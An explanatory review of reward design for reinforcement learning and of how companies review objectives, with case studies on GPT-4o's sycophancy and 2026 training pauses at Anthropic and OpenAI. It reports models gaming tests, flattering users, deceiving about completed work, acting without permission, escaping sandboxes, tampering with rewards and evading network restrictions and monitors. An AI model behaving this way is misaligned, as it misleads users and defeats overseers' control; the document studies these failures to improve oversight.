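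Other parts of the training replace some of the terms a longer reward would contain. An episode ends when anything other than a foot touches the ground. Mirrored copies of the training data encourage a symmetrical walk, and the penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up. A designer who copied only the short list of reward terms might get a robot that behaves very differently.

The same caution applies to *STRIDE* (2026), which teaches humanoids to walk with a reward that needs only the robot's built-in motion sensor. It reports 81 per cent fewer falls during training, but it compares different joint-control settings, with and without mirrored data, so the result is not evidence that the reward reduced falls.

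Requirements can also be written as constraints. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) proposes constraints as a more direct way to specify behaviour, but concludes that no single method suits every application.

One experiment varies the number of reward terms. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) trained a mobile robot on two terms that help with the task, and then with various constraint terms added. Every added constraint lowered the success rate during training. But the shorter reward ignored those constraints, which designers add because they matter. The paper uses the shorter reward only as a starting point before training on the full one. The result shows that a reward with fewer terms is easier to learn from, but not that it is safer.

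### Rewards tested under changed conditions

Two other studies deal with generalisation more directly. In the first, *From Sparse to Dense* (2025), agents started with a simple, sparse reward and later switched to a more elaborate, dense one. In a maze, they reached goal positions they had not trained on in fewer steps than agents with other reward schemes. They also settled on solutions where small changes to the network matter less, which the paper associates with better generalisation.

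The strongest counter-evidence to the idea that simpler is safer comes from Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They made a reward more elaborate on purpose so that agents would cope with altered physics:

training reward = original reward + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is one measurement of the robot's state or one of its actions, and each w is a weight between −5 and 5. These terms can change which policy is best, unlike the cancelling bonuses of Ng and colleagues.

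An agent first trains on the original reward with normal physics. A search program then generates 60 sets of weights, and a copy of the agent trains briefly on each, still with normal physics. These 60 agents run in 25 simulators where properties such as mass, friction or gravity range from a tenth to three times their normal values. The simulators return only a score under the original reward. The program uses the scores to improve the weights, and the best agent becomes the starting point for the next round. In effect, the method automates the earlier advice to judge each reward in held-out conditions.

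The researchers compared it with an agent trained only on the original reward in normal physics, and with domain randomisation, which trains an agent directly in many versions of the simulator. They tested all of them in 100 new versions. The table gives the average score over five trials:

| Task | Original reward | Domain randomisation | Added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
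| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

Agents trained with added reward terms beat those trained on the original reward in all four tasks. Domain randomisation did better in two. Performance held up in most tasks when one physical property went beyond the range used in the search, but dropped when two did.

The comparison with the original reward is uneven, though. The agent trained on that reward had 30 million steps and no contact with the 25 altered simulators. A full search of 100 rounds involves 6,000 short training runs, or about 490 million steps, and keeps the agents that do best in altered physics. Some of the gain could come from picking the best of so many agents. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the same search with the reward left unchanged. The study shows that an agent trained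 on an elaborate reward can cope with new physics, but without that test it doesn't show that the extra terms are the reason. It also doesn't show what would happen with a sparse original reward, because the ones it used were already dense.

### Checkable answers and their loopholes

The simplest common reward for language models is a verifiable one, computed by a fixed check. DeepSeek relied on such rewards for reasoning in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). R1-Zero, the version it trained by reinforcement learning alone, was rewarded for final answers in mathematics that matched the known ones and for computer programs that passed test cases. It was also rewarded for putting its reasoning in the required place.

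DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because it found that they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. DeepSeek was reporting from experience and did not give a side-by-side comparison. During training, the accuracy of its model R1-Zero on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

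R1-Zero's simple reward rules checked answers and layout but not readability. The model produced correct answers, but it mixed languages and was hard to follow. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered accuracy. It also added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no simple rule can check.

A fixed check can also have loopholes. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model trained on programming tasks with software tests as the reward. It learned to end the program before all the tests had run, and to raise an error that made the testing software skip them. The goal was simple, but the program that checked it was flawed, so the length of a reward's formula is a poor guide to how many ways there are to cheat.

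Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured this kind of cheating in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They changed software tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on one set of these tasks. Hiding the tests from the models almost eliminated the cheating. The experiment tested finished models, so it can't show how much of the cheating came from training on verifiable rewards.

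### Rubrics with many criteria

Rules can't check the answers to most questions, so researchers have tried rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a second language model uses to grade each response. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to name the likely cause, mention a danger sign and avoid recommending a harmful drug.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics with a single overall rating from a language model. The first version of the paper reports that rubrics, the more detailed reward, gave a relative improvement of up to 28 per cent on a set of medical questions. But the benchmark also marks answers with rubrics, which may favour a model trained on them. The best results came when the marking model read all the criteria and gave one overall score, rather than when a formula added up the weighted criteria. A long list of criteria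 may therefore help even where a weighted sum isn't the best way to combine them.

More criteria did not end reward hacking. For *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues built more than 10,000 rubrics, but their model still learned to open by praising the user's question and to praise its own answer. They then added a rubric that penalised both habits, much as a robot designer adds a reward term after watching a video.

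### The results side by side

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Better result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasan and colleagues | −1 per step or distance to target | Speed in the training task | Simpler | Episode rules |
| *Trajectory Planning of Robotic Manipulator in Dynamic Environment Exploiting DRL* | Sparse or dense | Success in training conditions | Sparse | One dense run had not converged |
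| Pasumarti and colleagues, one drone | Passing gates or progress | Success and speed on the training track | Sparse on one obstacle track, dense on clear tracks | Little |
| Pasumarti and colleagues, real drones | Passing gates or progress | Speed gap and crashes after transfer | Sparse | Competition in training |
| Jaeger and colleagues, CARLA | Route completion or several added terms | Driving score in training towns | Depends on mini-batch size | Little |
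| Jaeger and colleagues, nuPlan | Multiplied penalties or tuned, added terms | Benchmark score | Tuned | Twice the data |
| *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* | With or without constraint terms | Success during training | Fewer terms | How much of the goal the reward covered |
| Seo and colleagues | None between rewards | Speed tracking | No comparison | – |
| *STRIDE* | None between rewards | Falls during training | No comparison | – |
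| *From Sparse to Dense* | Switching or other schemes | Steps to new goals in a maze | Switching | Timing of the rewards |
| Usaratniwart and colleagues | With or without tuned terms | Score under altered physics | More terms | Extra simulators, selection, training time |
| DeepSeek | None between rewards | Accuracy in reasoning | No comparison | – |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Rubric or single rating | Quality of medical answers | Rubric | Benchmark also uses rubrics |

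Only three rows compare how agents trained with different rewards perform in new conditions: the real drones, the maze and the altered physics. One result favours the sparse reward, one favours switching from a sparse to a dense reward, and one favours the reward with more terms. Only the drone study counts crashes, and none of the three measures harm to people.

In the 2026 benchmark of automated design methods, a simple search procedure worked best, but such a procedure can still produce a long reward, so the result doesn't add evidence for simple rewards. Its winners were also chosen by task success in the simulators where the agents trained, so the benchmark didn't test how the agents behave elsewhere.

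### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of reward terms while making sure each reward covers the goal equally well, and then tested the agents in new conditions. The mobile-robot study comes closest, but its shorter rewards leave out part of what the designer wanted.

Researchers could run such an experiment by starting with a reward that specifies the task and adding zero, three or ten cancelling bonuses, so that every version has the same best policy. They would give each version the same amount of tuning and training data, then change the physics or the layout and record successes, unintended behaviour and damage separately. This would isolate the effect of extra guidance. Testing the terms designers normally write would be harder, because they would first have to show that the long and short rewards describe the same goal, for example by comparing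 their alignment scores on the same varied set of runs.

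## Reviewing objectives in products already in use

Unlike a researcher working in a simulator, a company that changes the objective of a product in use tests the change on its customers. Its reviewers learn how real people respond, but only after any mistake has reached those customers. Facebook and OpenAI have both had to correct the objective of a product already in use.

### Weights in Facebook's news feed

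Facebook sorts its news feed with a ranking formula, roughly a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that a user will like, react to or comment on each post. Posts with the highest totals come first. Staff choose the weights and revise them after seeing the effects, much as reward designers do. The formula isn't a reinforcement-learning reward, though, because no agent learns to accumulate the score over time.

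In 2018, Facebook changed the formula to favour posts that led people to interact with each other. Comments and emotional reactions, such as the love and anger buttons, counted for more than a plain like. The table shows how this can reorder a feed. The probabilities and the new weights (1 for a like, 3 for a reaction and 10 for a comment) are invented.

| Post | Like | Reaction | Comment | Total with equal weights | Total with new weights |
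|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Angry political claim | 5% | 10% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.85 |

A team that measures success by comments and reactions would expect and welcome a rise in both, even if some of it came from people commenting on posts that made them angry. Facebook's own researchers warned that the formula was spreading divisive posts, and that angry reactions were especially common on misinformation. The company lowered the weight of the anger reaction in stages, eventually to zero. Outsiders know about these warnings mainly from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, released in 2021.

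In the invented example, giving anger no weight would lower the political post's score from 0.85 to 0.55, if all its reactions were angry. The post's comments alone are worth 0.5, so it would still rank above the photo. Removing one bad signal may do little when another raises the scores of the same posts, so reviewers need to check the feed again after each correction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

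OpenAI's case did involve reinforcement learning. In late April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened briefly the following week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and at greater length on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

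According to the longer account, OpenAI trains each update on several reward signals at once. These signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written principles for how its models should behave) and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes related to memory and more recent data.

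Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.6 higher than a flattering one, and three new changes favour the flattering answer by 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2. The frank answer stays ahead with any two of the changes, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05.

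OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither account gives the weights or describes retraining the model with one change left out, which would help show how much each change contributed.

### What the checks found before release

OpenAI did test the combined model before releasing it, but most of the tests were not looking for flattery:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
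| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model behaves in practice | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Tests for sycophancy | – | None in the release process |

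The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because it counted thumbs-up ratings as a sign of success, and training had already rewarded the model for earning them. A better check would have been a measure not used in training, such as a survey asking users some weeks later whether the model's advice had been sound.

The testers came closest to finding the sycophancy, but they did not name it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and were researching related problems, but none of that research had become a release test. A few experienced people felt uneasy about the update, but its test results were good. OpenAI chose to launch it and later called this the wrong decision.

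Willison (2025), a software developer, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and trial results over the testers' judgment. Interconnects is more sympathetic, noting that strange models are common during development and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If this happened often, letting any uneasy tester block a release would also have blocked many good ones.

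Staff could instead respond to a vague objection with a specific test. In this case, they could have shown the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compared the answers. If the model had praised the plan only when it was the user's, staff would have had a measurable fault to explain the testers' unease.

### Withdrawal and changes to the process

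OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal measurements had made the problem clear. That night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The review after release worked fairly quickly, but by then the model had been in use for several days in a product with 500 million weekly users.

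The longer account promises several changes to the release process. OpenAI said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy
- let behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch, even when user trials look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes offer new versions first to users who volunteer to try them
- announce small updates and list their known limitations

In its shorter account, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would address the fault in the reward more directly than another release test would. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. Any such measure takes time to collect, and the company may want to release an update within weeks.

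Some later evidence suggests that a model's behaviour can now block a launch at OpenAI. In September 2026, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's tests found these faults before the public did. However, one cancelled release can't show how many faults the tests miss. Deception about completed work is also easier to check than flattery, because a tester can compare the model's claims with a record of its actions.

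### A record for the next reviewer

Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports in 2022 to document systems that keep changing after release. A team updates the report each time it revises the system, so a later reviewer can see what the system was optimising, why the team chose that objective and when to review it again. The log of reward versions recommended earlier for designers does a similar job on a smaller scale, but a Reward Report also covers the people the product affects and the signs that should prompt another review.

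For the GPT-4o update, a short version might look like this. The last row is invented, and the others draw on OpenAI's accounts.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What does training optimise? | The existing reward signals plus thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with the old and new weights |
| Why add the ratings? | A thumbs-down usually points to a real fault |
| How could they mislead? | People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and a rating reflects a moment rather than the effects of long use |
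| What will test the result? | Offline tests, expert testers and a user trial that partly relies on the same ratings |
| What has nobody tested? | Sycophancy |
| Who has doubts? | Some expert testers, who find the behaviour slightly off |
| When must someone look again? | Before release if a tester objects, two days after release, and whenever a weight changes |

The record is valuable because it shows the third, fifth and sixth rows together to whoever approves the launch, when each is easy to set aside on its own. The rows describe a new reward that may favour flattery, a release process with no test for flattery, and testers who sense a problem.

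A written record doesn't guarantee a better decision. Facebook's researchers also put their warnings in writing, and the company took years to cut the weight of angry reactions to zero. OpenAI's managers knew about the testers' doubts and launched anyway. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a Reward Report. No good evidence yet shows whether companies that keep such records make fewer mistakes.

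### Anthropic's review of its training environments

By 2026, companies were training language models to carry out long tasks with software tools. A bad reward could do harm before any product release, so reviews had to cover the training itself. An environment for these models consists of a task, the tools the model can use, and the program that scores the result. A company may train one model on many environments, so reviewing the reward means checking many separate scoring programs.

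Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the work grew beyond what the reviewers could handle. In February, staff noticed that a model in training had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy saved before these habits appeared, and changed the training environments.

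By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that it had accidentally scored the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, in some training runs. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the underlying software, wrote a specification that every reward and environment must meet, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before it returned to training. They flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings.

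The freeze did not end the problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes, the isolated computers in which models train (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August, most training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.

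Anthropic also found that automated monitors had correctly flagged some environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Adding human approval isn't enough to fix this, because the reviewers already had that power. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. It could also estimate its reviewers' error rate by planting a few known faults among the environments and counting how many the reviewers let through.

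Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew a model could cheat, to find out how much damage such environments can do. In simulations, the resulting model tried to escape its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several public Claude models did not misbehave as much. This is good evidence that flawed rewards can cause serious misbehaviour. But the training concentrated on environments with known faults, so the experiment can't show how much harm the smaller share of them in ordinary training did, or how much harm the April freeze prevented.

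Anthropic believes its review work is a major reason its released models are unlikely to behave as badly. A comparison of models trained with and without the new checks would settle the question, but Anthropic has not published one. In a later assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic said its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests based on the incidents, which should catch a repeat more reliably than new kinds of misbehavior.

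### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused work several times in the same period, and the pauses show which problems its reviews could and couldn't catch. The first pause came after limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote tests based on those failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. As with GPT-4o, users found the problem, but this time they were employees.

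In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones and looked for evidence that the models behaved as intended. It also said it would require stronger evidence of this throughout training.

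Under the new rules, automated monitors check training runs in which capable models use tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it watches. Continuous monitoring fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule that faster agents need more frequent checks.

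An incident tested these controls a month later, in September. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that a model in training got round OpenAI's network restrictions. The monitors raised an alarm, but the automatic stop failed and staff had to end the run by hand. The resulting pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later safety statement. OpenAI has since built a system that it says can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

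The September incident shows that detection can work even when the automatic response fails. A team that tests only whether its monitors raise alarms would have missed the failed response, so it should also rehearse the shutdown. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI and covers only the time after somebody gives the order.

### Safety cases before training continues

These pauses came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that before developers continue any reinforcement learning on the most advanced models, they should justify it with structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy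 in a given context.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "continuing this run will not cause serious harm". Supporting claims might be that the rewards don't encourage cheating, that the model can't leave its sandbox and that staff can stop it in time. Each claim needs its own evidence. After the September incident, for example, OpenAI could not have cited its automatic stop as evidence for the last one. Reviewers can challenge one claim at a time, which is easier than judging a general assurance that the model is safe.

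The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Those most relevant to rewards ask developers to:

- check training tasks with both AI agents and people
- adjust the scoring so that attempts to cheat lose reward
- keep automatic graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning
- track whether models recognise tests, and set limits that block further work

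The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow all of them and still release a model with poor controls. OpenAI also described full safety cases as a goal it was working towards, and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

By 18 November, OpenAI was reporting as practice what it had earlier described as an aspiration. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release. This does not establish how demanding the reviews are. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't establish that either, because OpenAI made the decision at about the time it published its first guidelines.

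Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to relying on safety cases at all. He considers a system in which companies must convince outside auditors before deploying a model. He argues that this review may come too late, because a company can cause harm before deployment, for example if somebody steals its research. Nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to approve the model.

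Westover's objection about timing applies less to OpenAI's guidelines, which require the argument before training continues, but his objection about evidence applies fully. A safety case also can't rest on the reward alone, because almost any inexact reward can provably favour the wrong policy. Claims about containment are easier to support, because a team can attack its own sandbox and report what happened. But failing to find a way out doesn't prove that there is none, and the September incident shows how a small gap can remain.

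Outside reviewers could make the evidence more credible. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's finding that some of its graders had seen models' reasoning by mistake, an error Anthropic had also found in its own training. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to records and staff to investigate its break-ins. Both companies chose to allow these reviews, so outsiders still depend on their cooperation.

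Governments had issued advice by late 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several methods of managing risk, especially now that risks arise during development. The institute offers to help the industry develop standards and does not seek to impose them. US agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise companies to start or resume training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, and to confirm that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident.
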